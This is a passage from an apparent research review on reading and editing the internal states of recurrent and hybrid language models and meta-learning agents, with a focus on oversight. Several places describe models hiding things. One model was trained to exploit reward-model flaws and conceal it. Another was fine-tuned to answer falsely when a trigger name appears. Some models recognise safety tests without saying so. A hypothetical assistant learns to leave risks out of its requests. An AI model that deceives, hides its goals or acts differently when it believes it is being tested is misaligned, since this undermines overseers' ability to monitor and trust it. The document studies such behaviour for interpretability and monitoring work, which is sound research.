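2. They reduced the network's state to as many dimensions as the ideal learner's, keeping the directions in which it varied most.
3. Using 500 episodes, they trained a small translator network to convert one system's states into the other's.
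4. On 500 further episodes, they measured the error in the translated states. They also checked whether the receiving system, working from a translated state, gave the same output as the original system.

Translation from the network to the ideal learner worked well in almost all cases, for both states and outputs. In translation from the ideal learner to the network, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, the coin sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal learner the same counts and therefore the same state, but they may leave a network in two different states. The counts don't determine which of the two states a translator should produce.

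The direction that worked is the useful one for reading a network, because it recovers what an ideal learner would believe. Writing a chosen belief into a network is harder, because several of the network's states may represent the same belief.

Successful translation is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Mikulik and colleagues ran the same test on untrained networks, and the errors in the translated states were often no larger than for trained ones. They suspect that a large random network sends almost every input history to a different state, so a translator can work out the counts from the state even though the network itself cannot use them. A few dimensions captured 88–97% of the variation in the states after training and 93–98% before it, so this concentration is not a sign of learning either.

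*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on harder tasks with two kinds of network. One learned only from reward, as in RL². In the other, the recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate part learned to choose actions. Both passed the recurrent state through a narrow layer before choosing an action.

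On ordinary bandits, both kinds of network earned close to the ideal return, but the narrow layer of the predictive network matched the ideal beliefs more closely. The recurrent layers of both kinds still held more information than the minimum. The training objective can therefore make one network much easier to read than another that behaves equally well.

The predictive networks also did better on some hard tasks. In the Tiger task, a player chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The player can listen for an unreliable clue, at a penalty of 1. When the tiger could move and the clues were poor, only the predictive networks came close to the ideal return. They also did better when the clues became more reliable than in training, scoring −15.9 compared with −25.6 for the networks trained on reward alone.

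### Transplanting what an agent has learned

A network may not act on the information that can be decoded from its state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* by changing the state. Their agents included ordinary recurrent networks and Mamba models, trained on mazes and simple video games. In the mazes, the agent saw only the nine squares around it on a 10 by 10 grid. Whenever it reached the goal, the software returned it to the start without changing its state.

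After a few episodes, an agent settled on one route, and its state then cycled through the same values in every episode. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the state, it usually returned to this cycle. Recovery took much longer in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving opponents make each episode different. Knowledge stored in the state can survive moderate disturbance, at least when episodes repeat.

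Li and colleagues then looked for directions in the state that correlated with features of the route. They found ten such pairs with correlations above 0.7. In a random network made to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three pairs.

To test causation, the researchers took the state of an agent that had already settled on the best route, randomised everything except the part along the route-related directions, and gave the result to an agent starting on the maze. Such agents most often settled on the best route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 for agents that had to explore. The advantage disappeared when the researchers instead randomised only the route-related directions.

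This is strong evidence that the agent's knowledge of the maze lay in a small part of its state. It also means an operator could give knowledge of a place to a copy of the agent that has never visited it, without changing the copy's slow weights. But Li and colleagues studied agents that had finished adapting, so they did not show how rewards move the state from its starting point to the final loop.

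### Memory size matters more than the number of parameters

The agents described so far learned within narrow families of tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied what a network needs to acquire a learning method that works on a wider range of tasks. They made each new task from a standard set of handwritten digits by mixing the pixels of every image with a random matrix and shuffling the labels, keeping the matrix and the shuffle fixed within the task. A transformer read labelled examples one by one and had to classify each new image before seeing its label.

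What the transformer learned depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing. With at least 8,192, it could also learn new tasks, including ones made from pictures of clothing. An evaluator who tested only the training tasks could not tell whether the transformer was identifying a task or had learned how to learn new ones, because accuracy rises with the number of examples in both cases.

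After 99 examples of an unfamiliar digit task, the transformer classified the next image correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples and 25.4% for a meta-trained LSTM. For clothing images, the figures were 62.2%, 50.8% and 28.1%. On small colour photographs, the transformer scored only 19.4%, where guessing would give 10%, so its method worked across different kinds of images but was not strong.

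Kirsch and colleagues suspected that the LSTM had too little memory, so they trained several architectures with states of different sizes. Architectures with equally large states learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed greatly. Parameter count predicted learning less well than state size did.

The number of weights in a network can differ greatly from the size of its state. An LSTM with 1,000 cells has 4 million recurrent weights but a state of only 2,000 numbers. A transformer with four layers of width 256 has about 3 million weights, but after 100 tokens its cache holds 204,800 numbers, roughly 100 times as many as the LSTM's state.

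The architectures also differed in other ways, such as how easy they are to train, so comparing them cannot completely isolate the effect of memory. Later work on linear attention comes closer to isolating it. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) attributes these models' weak retrieval from long texts mainly to their small state, and aims to enlarge the state without adding parameters. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, holding the state fixed while varying the width and parameter count. Recall depended mainly on the size of the state and rose roughly in proportion to it. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the models could recall about one association for every 36 numbers in the state.

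At that rate, a 128 by 128 matrix would hold about 455 associations, more than the limit of 128 given earlier for retrieval without interference. Recall can succeed despite some interference, because the right token only has to score higher than the others. Accuracy declined gradually as the researchers added associations.

These later experiments measured recall, which is only part of learning. But together with the results of Kirsch and colleagues, they indicate that the size of a model's state is a better predictor of how much it can learn in use than its parameter count.

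### Decoding beliefs in larger models

Several studies have looked for the beliefs of an ideal observer in transformers and language models, using sources that researchers can analyse exactly, such as hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer, who sees only the symbols, keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every symbol. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent networks and transformers trained on such sources represent these probabilities linearly, so a fixed matrix can translate their activations into the observer's beliefs.

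*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the result to off-the-shelf language models. The researchers gave the models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Once a language model had processed at least 15,000 symbols, they trained a linear probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from the activations, on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The probe recovered the ideal beliefs much better than shuffled or random ones.

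Beliefs about the hidden state are related to predictions of the next symbol, so a model that holds only the predictions might seem to hold the beliefs too. The researchers therefore calculated how much belief information should remain beyond the prediction for each source, and their results agreed with the calculation. In one source, the prediction already determines the belief, and the probe found nothing extra there, which makes it unlikely that the probe was detecting structure that wasn't there.

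More natural text gave weaker results. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes documents in which a hidden variable moved among eight states. The best probe accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. It identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A probe on a control model whose activations barely reflected the observer's beliefs could still guess the current state better than chance, so high accuracy on the state can overstate how well a probe has read the beliefs.

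The gap between decoding and use also appears in language models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that a probe could identify the task fairly continuously throughout the context. But when the researchers transplanted activations into a prompt with no instructions or examples, the model performed the task only if the activations came from certain key tokens. Someone monitoring a model could therefore identify the task from activations that have little effect on what the model does.

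### Reading a state when nobody knows the ideal answer

In most of these experiments, researchers could calculate the right belief at every step and use it to train and check the translator. Nobody can calculate the right beliefs for an assistant that has read a company's correspondence for a year. Mikulik and colleagues point out that their method does not require an ideal learner and could compare any two agents, but that comparison would show only whether the two work alike, not what either has learned. It would also need sample inputs that cover most of what the agents might encounter, which the researchers consider the main difficulty in scaling up.

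An agent's states can instead be compared with its behaviour. Li and colleagues related states to routes, which required a numerical measure of how similar two routes are. This is simple in a flat maze, but they expect it to become harder for a robot arm with many joints. Comparing states with behaviour also misses anything an agent has learned but not yet acted on.

Researchers can also probe activations for goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), the researchers trained a transformer on recordings of agents moving around a grid, without goal labels. Linear probes could then identify the agent's current subgoal from the frozen transformer's activations. Their accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network and, after long training, fell again near the output. The transformer had learned the subgoals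 without labels, but the researchers still needed to know them to train and score the probes.

An agent can act perfectly without storing everything an auditor would like to read. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) proves that an agent's memory must retain the information about its environment that affects its decisions. This does not guarantee that anyone can decode from that memory how the environment works. To prove that stronger result, the researchers had to assume additional goals that test the agent's one-step predictions, and a memory that holds enough information to evaluate them. In the bandit example, a player with one pull left needs to know only which arm is better. If its state keeps just that, the player still makes the ideal choice, but no probe can recover the estimate of 5/7.

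## Experiments that read the recurrent state of language models

Researchers who read a language model's state usually have no ideal learner to compare it with, but they can use the model's last step, which turns internal numbers into words. Most tools for reading language models apply that step to numbers from earlier in the computation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

As a language model processes a token, each layer reads the residual stream, a vector for that token, and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector, h, to get norm(h), then multiplies the result by a matrix U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

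The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies this last step to the vector h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

scores = U norm(h)

It often gives meaningless words in early layers, where the model represents information differently. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, which researchers train so that the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

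scores = U norm(Ah + b)

The tuned lens therefore looks for the next word, but an overseer may care more about concepts that the model will use later or never write down. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed the Jacobian lens to find these. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in h changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 texts, including effects on later tokens as well as the current one. The average, J, then stands in for all the remaining layers:

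scores = U norm(Jh)

Suppose a small change to h in some direction raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in every text. The average effect is 2, so the lens associates that direction with "Paris". If the same change raises the score by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the others, the average is zero and the lens shows nothing. The lens therefore finds concepts that generally make the model more likely to produce the matching words, but it can miss information that the model uses differently depending on context.

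In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing the directions for these words could make the model behave harmfully in ways it had not before. Gurnee and colleagues note that the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and that the basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

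### Earlier work on Mamba and RWKV

Researchers developed these lenses on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried existing tools on Mamba and RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. Much as in transformers, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions of the next word improved with depth.

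They also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear probe trained only on prompts where the model answered truthfully could still pick out the right answers in prompts containing "Bob". So the model's activations carried information that contradicted its output. However, both the probe and the lens read the residual stream, not the recurrent state.

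Paulo and colleagues edited the state. They recorded it after a prompt asking for French and after one asking for English, then took the difference. When they added half of that difference to the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model, just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, the model wrote the story in French. A single addition was enough because the state carries over from token to token, whereas steering through the residual stream usually means adding a vector at every token. The experiment shows that changing the state can control later output, but it didn't require reading what the state contained.

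A later study, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found layers in Mamba and related models where information seemed to pass through a narrow bottleneck. Multiplying certain activations there by a constant raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27%, but this did not indicate what the activations meant.

### Reading concepts from Mamba's state

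Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state. They wrote each layer's state as a vector s and averaged the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to s. The full version includes effects that pass through later states, so it can detect something the model stores now and uses several words later. A restricted version includes only what the layer reads out of the state at the current token. Both versions need only the frozen model and 1,000 Wikipedia passages, cut to 128 tokens, and neither learns from examples of concepts.

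The researchers fitted lenses to the recurrent state and the residual stream of four models: Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3, each with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. For comparison, they used Pythia, a transformer of similar size, and Nemotron-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers with 3 billion parameters active at a time.

The tests covered six families of tasks with known intermediate concepts. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model can first identify Seattle, which the prompt does not mention, and then answer Canada. Wang and Reid recorded the best rank the intermediate concept reached in any layer. On their scale, a concept that ranks first among all tokens scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top 100 scores 0. These scores measure how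 well the lens recovers the concept, whether or not the model answers correctly.

The table shows the average scores for Mamba-2, using the full state lens.

| Task family | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best of three lenses | State | State and residual stream combined | State with its entries shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking several facts | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
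| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

Reading the state worked better than reading the residual stream in all six families. For order of operations, part of the gap comes from the choice of lens. The tuned lens reads the residual stream better there than the Jacobian lens does, and using it shrinks the state's lead from 0.335 to 0.129. For typo correction, the Jacobian lens was already the best lens for reading the residual stream, so the large gap remains.

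The last column is a control for luck, since a concept might rank high in at least one of the 63 layers by chance. Shuffling the state's entries before applying the lens destroys their meaning but keeps the number of chances the same. Most scores then fall almost to zero, so luck explains little of the result. Poetry is the weakest case, with an unshuffled score of only 0.101.

The other Mamba models gave similar but less uniform results. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens in five families for Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and in four for the other version. The state and residual readings added together beat the residual stream alone in at least five families for every Mamba model. An overseer who reads only the residual stream of such a model will therefore miss concepts readable in its state.

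Wang and Reid also tested whether a few directions would be enough. When they kept only the 16 output directions that the state and residual lenses shared most closely, the combined scores fell by a median of 66%. Removing only those 16 directions changed the scores much less. The readable content is therefore spread across too many directions for a monitor to find it by tracking only a few.

### Concepts that stay in the state

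The Space Needle prompt shows how a concept can persist in the state while it is missing from the residual stream. Both lenses recovered "Seattle" at the end of the word "Needle". In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens then ranked Seattle first at every token up to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle fell out of the top 100 in every layer over the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

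Another prompt, which asked about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, gave the opposite result. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in the state. The model still gave the right month number, 5, so a concept's absence from the state lens does not show that the model isn't using it. Perhaps the model identified the month only just before answering and didn't need to store it.

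Wang and Reid chose these prompts as illustrations, so the prompts do not show how common each pattern is. To measure persistence more generally, they gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries and first names. After each word, they counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens found an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. The residual lens found an average of 2.1 in Pythia.

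Pythia keeps earlier words in its key-value cache, which the residual lens does not read, so the difference between it and the recurrent models does not mean that it remembers less. The counts also do not measure the capacity of the recurrent state, because they depend heavily on how the state is read. When Wang and Reid read all 63 available layers of Mamba-1 instead of a small selection, its count rose from 0.3 to 7.5. Another method, which breaks each reading down into a combination of words, gave counts of about 18.7 for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. The counts are best treated as evidence that some earlier words remain readable.

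### Why the raw state looks meaningless

A lens needs the slow weights as well as the state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a setting simple enough to work out exactly. Its models read pairs of symbols, such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and must return 3 when B appears again.

The reported mechanism works like the additive fast-weight memory described earlier. The layer stores each value under a code for the key before it, and the code is a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary.

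Suppose, for example, that the codes are

- A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- B = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- C = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

Storing 6 under A, 3 under B and 7 under C gives the state (8, 5, 1, −2), which contains none of the stored numbers. Multiplying the state by the code for B gives 4 − 2.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. The codes for A and C likewise return 6 and 7. A person can recover the stored numbers exactly from the state, but only with the codes.

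Koren and colleagues apply this idea to every possible key at once. They multiply the state on one side by the codes for all the keys, and on the other by the matrices that turn the layer's output into tokens. This gives a table with a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key. The stored pairs stand out in this table, even though the raw state shows no visible pattern. Everything they multiply the state by comes from the slow weights.

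Real codes overlap, so the stored pairs interfere slightly. For reliable recall, the product of the state size and the embedding size (the length of each token's vector) must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts doubles the required product, as does increasing the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to about a million.

The proofs cover a single simplified layer, whose output goes almost directly to the vocabulary. In Mamba-2, dozens of later layers can transform what comes out of the state, and the stored information may be an inferred concept such as Seattle instead of a word from the prompt. The Jacobian lens replaces the exact decoding with an average over many texts, which can fit an individual text poorly. Wang and Reid compared the derivatives at the same layer of Mamba-2's residual stream across 200 texts. The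 average similarity was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means no relation. They did not make this comparison for the state.

### Reading a concept, producing it and reasoning with it

To find out whether the readable concepts affect what a model does, Wang and Reid edited the directions that their lenses had found. They tried two kinds of edit. A coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of two concepts in the activation. The sign-guarded edit, which they introduce, always pushes from the original concept towards the new one:

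new x = x + |x·a|(b − a)

Here x is the state or residual vector, and a and b are unit vectors in the directions of the original and new concepts. Suppose a and b are orthogonal, and x has components of −3 along "Canada" and 1 along "Brazil". Exchanging the components gives 1 and −3, which favours Canada, although the aim was to promote Brazil. The guarded edit gives −6 and 4, which favours Brazil.

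In the simplest test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. An edit succeeded if it brought a chosen alternative, initially outside the top ten, into the five most likely next tokens. Exchanges applied only to the state succeeded in 1 of 335 trials on Mamba-2. Guarded edits succeeded in 258 of the same trials, and random edits of the same size in none. The guarded edits could change the state more than the exchanges did, so the two were not compared at equal strength. However, even a much smaller guarded edit improved the alternative's rank in 332 of the 335 trials, good evidence that the direction of the edit itself matters.

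A harder test required the model to reason with the new concept. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about the physicist's first name, the right answer becomes "Isaac". In a third test, the researchers inserted an unrelated concept into the state, told the model that this might happen, and asked what it detected. The table shows the results of changing only the state.

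| Model | New concept enters the top five | Right answer based on the new concept | Model names the inserted concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 93 of 99 |

All four models readily produced a concept that the researchers had written into the state, but only Mamba-3 used it in reasoning with any regularity. Before any edit, each Mamba model already gave one answer out of 90 that counted as right, so Mamba-1's single success is no better than its baseline. When Wang and Reid edited the state and the residual stream together, Mamba-3's successes fell from 16 to zero. It often gave the new concept itself as the answer, and in the Einstein example, all four models answered "Newton".

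The low figures for reasoning have several possible causes. The models were weak even without edits, when the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly and Nemotron answered 49. Mamba-1's reasoning test also edited only 12 layers of the state. With 33 layers, the restricted lens and a different edit, Mamba-1 reached 7 of 90. These edits seldom changed the reasoning, but a better edit might do so.

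The figures for naming an inserted concept also need careful interpretation, because the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, which already stated that the model had detected an injected thought. The model only had to fill in the word. This tests whether the inserted information can reach the output, but not whether the model would detect tampering or report its own state accurately.

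Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from Mamba-2's state, across the middle half of the network, and the model still correctly answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. The concepts were readable in the state, but the model could evidently do without those directions, perhaps because the same information was also available in the residual stream or elsewhere in the state. Finding a worrying concept in the state would be a reason to investigate, but erasing the concept might not change the model's behaviour.

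### Replacing what a single token writes

An effect may be easier to establish for a single write to the memory than for the whole state. Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid language model, in *WriteSAE*. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Young made each pattern an outer product, the same form as the layer's own writes, so that one pattern could replace what one token writes.

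In tests at 4,851 positions, Young replaced a write with the matching pattern and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted. In 92.4% of cases, they shifted less than when Young deleted the write. But the replacement was far from perfect. The median shift was 0.40 in one of the three layers tested, compared with 1.09 for deletion, and 2.07 in another, compared with 2.82.

Young also derived a formula for how much such a pattern changes a later word's score. It multiplies how much of the pattern has survived the layer's decay, how well the later query matches the pattern's key, and how well the pattern's value matches the word. For the median of eight patterns, the formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured effects. Young then used it to choose what to write into the state. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation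 after the edit, up from a third before it. Young believes this was the first such steering in a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV.

The patterns are not yet a reliable way to read a state. Young could describe some of them, such as one that appears on parts of newly introduced names, but retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual patterns. At one location in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the replacement test did no better than chance.

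### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words gives an overseer little idea of how the concepts relate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore trained language models to describe activations in prose. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone.

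Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another model. Without this step, the verbaliser produced nonsense. The systems accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations after this step, and 60 to 80% once training was finished. The training doesn't directly reward true statements, so the accuracy of the descriptions needs separate tests.

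In one case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model had inferred from its context that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found a likely cause in training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

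The descriptions were also tested in a controlled audit, in which an AI agent had to discover the reason for a model's odd behaviour. Researchers outside the study had trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on text saying that reward models prefer this. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the reason without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining texts, because those agents often found the relevant documents almost at once.

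This audit looked for knowledge that training had put into the slow weights, so it is only indirect evidence about lifetime learning. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the dishonest model, so it may have contributed knowledge from its own weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its experiments, where the verbaliser and the monitored model share a starting point.

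### Errors in the descriptions

The verbalisers often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. They could check only claims about the text, because there is nothing to compare claims about the model's beliefs with.

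For example, in their work on tests of model behaviour, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised more than 5% of the transcripts as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in its output. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected a real belief. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation encoding only the prompt's artificial style would produce the same drop. The descriptions can therefore help distinguish tests from ordinary use, but they do not establish that the model believes it is being tested.

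They can also miss things. In one evaluation, they showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. In the controlled audit, a verbaliser that read a later layer did not mention reward models.

Training a verbaliser for longer does not necessarily make its descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested verbalisers on Qwen3-8B, a transformer. All the verbalisers' scores improved during the first 100 training steps. The verbalisers then became worse at revealing the steps of mathematical reasoning and the period in which a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made them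 vague.

In the same study, Qwen3-8B judged an author's native language or a book's period more accurately when it received descriptions of its own activations than when it was asked to judge from the text, for almost every wording of the question. The activations therefore held information that the model could not readily report, which is a good reason to read them instead of only questioning the model.

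The main practical obstacle is the amount of text a verbaliser generates, about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. The personal assistant in the first section reads 30,000 tokens a day, so describing the activation at every token would take about 15 million tokens a day. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. This made it easier to detect passages in which the model had invented information, but harder to recover a secret word that was visible mainly at one position.

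### No verbaliser for recurrent state

These verbalisers all read the residual stream, and nobody appears to have published one that reads recurrent state. One difficulty is the size of the state. Mamba-2's residual stream has 2,560 numbers per token, while the recurrent state of a single Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 262,144 (16 heads with 16,384 each). Bazzani and Mossing have built a verbaliser that takes vectors from 28 layers at once, so the input can be more than one vector, but a full recurrent state would still be far larger than theirs.

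Researchers could apply an existing verbaliser design to the residual stream of a recurrent model. The verbaliser would describe what the model had retrieved from its state at that moment, so it could miss a concept that was stored but not retrieved, as Seattle was while Mamba-2 read about the border.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies verbalisers to the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original model. The verbalisers revealed most of the secret words that fine-tuning had taught the models, but other methods were better at detecting a broader kind of misbehaviour. The study did not compare copies of a model with the same slow weights but different states.

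### Hybrid models and long use

Reading a hybrid model's recurrent state, however accurately, misses what is stored in its attention cache. Wang and Reid read the state of Nemotron's 23 Mamba-2 layers, but not the keys and values in its attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models the linear-attention layers help to build the query, and the softmax layers use it to look up the stored information. The recurrent state might then indicate what is being looked up while the answer stays in the cache. This could be one reason the state lens found fewer list words in Nemotron than in the pure Mamba models.

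The evidence also comes mostly from small models. The pure Mamba models have at most 2.8 billion parameters and were not trained as assistants. The median match between Young's patterns and the layers' own writes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.26 in the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.09 at 27 billion.

The restriction to single tokens may be easier to lift. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a reader that scores phrases, though it needs a list of candidates. A learned strategy may be harder to capture than a phrase. For example, an assistant might learn over several months that a certain manager is faster to approve requests that leave out the risks. A lens might show "manager" and "risk" without revealing what the assistant had learned to do.

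No experiment has yet tested whether a state reader can detect goals or strategies that a model acquired over a long deployment. Wang and Reid's lenses average effects over passages of at most 128 tokens, and their test of persistence used lists of 80 words. Their experiments measured whether concepts such as cities, months and list words were readable shortly after the model had read or inferred them.

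## Memory in deployed models and what experts expect of it

Tools that read a model's state over a long deployment are most needed for products that keep a memory people can't read for weeks or months. Many released language models now have recurrent state, but the products their developers describe carry information from one session to the next as text. Nobody appears to have released a leading model that changes its slow weights while people use it.

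### Released models with recurrent state

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model is built on Kimi Delta Attention, one of the fast-weight rules compared earlier. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) counts 69 layers of this type among the model's 93, and the other 24 use attention over the whole text.

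Moonshot had introduced the design a year earlier in a model with 48 billion parameters, so the models using it have grown almost sixtyfold. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 fast-weight layers but limits the attention layers to looking up at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. Raschka also finds Kimi Delta Attention in another developer's model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August and describes it as ready for commercial use. It has the same size and design as the hybrid model whose state Wang and Reid read, and it accepts up to a million tokens. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger hybrid of the same kind, intended for agents that work alone for long periods. These designs are largely meant to reduce cost. NVIDIA argues in *LLM Info* that most calls such an agent makes to a model are routine,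 so speed and cost per call matter most.

| Model | Layers with recurrent state | Memory in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Attention over the whole text |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Attention to at most 2,048 selected tokens per query |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | Compressed and sparse attention |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Gated DeltaNet, three in every four | Attention |
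| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Mamba-2 | A few attention layers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba | Attention |

These are all open models, whose weights anyone can download, so their designs are public. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about architecture, and some of those models may have recurrent state too. Developers' documents are good evidence of the kind of memory a model has, but they don't record what running copies have stored or whether this has caused harm.

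### Saving the state between requests

The state of these models can outlast a single request. A program that uses a language model usually resends the whole conversation with every new message. Instead of reprocessing that text each time, the server can save the model's state and reload it when a later request begins with the same text. This technique, called prefix caching, saves a lot of money. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for input already in its cache. In coding work, more than 90% of input is in the cache, so the average input price is about $0.57 or less per million tokens.

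Prefix caching is harder with fast weights. With a key-value cache, the server can reuse whichever entries cover the shared text. But it can't recover an earlier state of a fast-weight matrix after later tokens have overwritten it, so it needs a copy saved at the right point. Moonshot wrote new code for this and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Most of NVIDIA's suggested settings for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning turn prefix caching on.

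Saving the state in this way hides little from an overseer, because the server reuses it only when the matching text arrives again. Kimi's launch post also warns that K3's answers may become highly unstable if the client's software doesn't send back all of the model's earlier reasoning. So K3 still relies on receiving the full text of a session, even though most of its layers have their own memory.

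One of NVIDIA's settings stores the Mamba state in 16-bit numbers and rounds them up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. If a memory could hold only whole numbers and the model repeatedly added 0.3, ordinary rounding would discard every addition, whereas random rounding would add 1 about three times in ten, which is right on average. Random rounding also makes the state harder to recompute exactly from a log, because an auditor would need the same random numbers.

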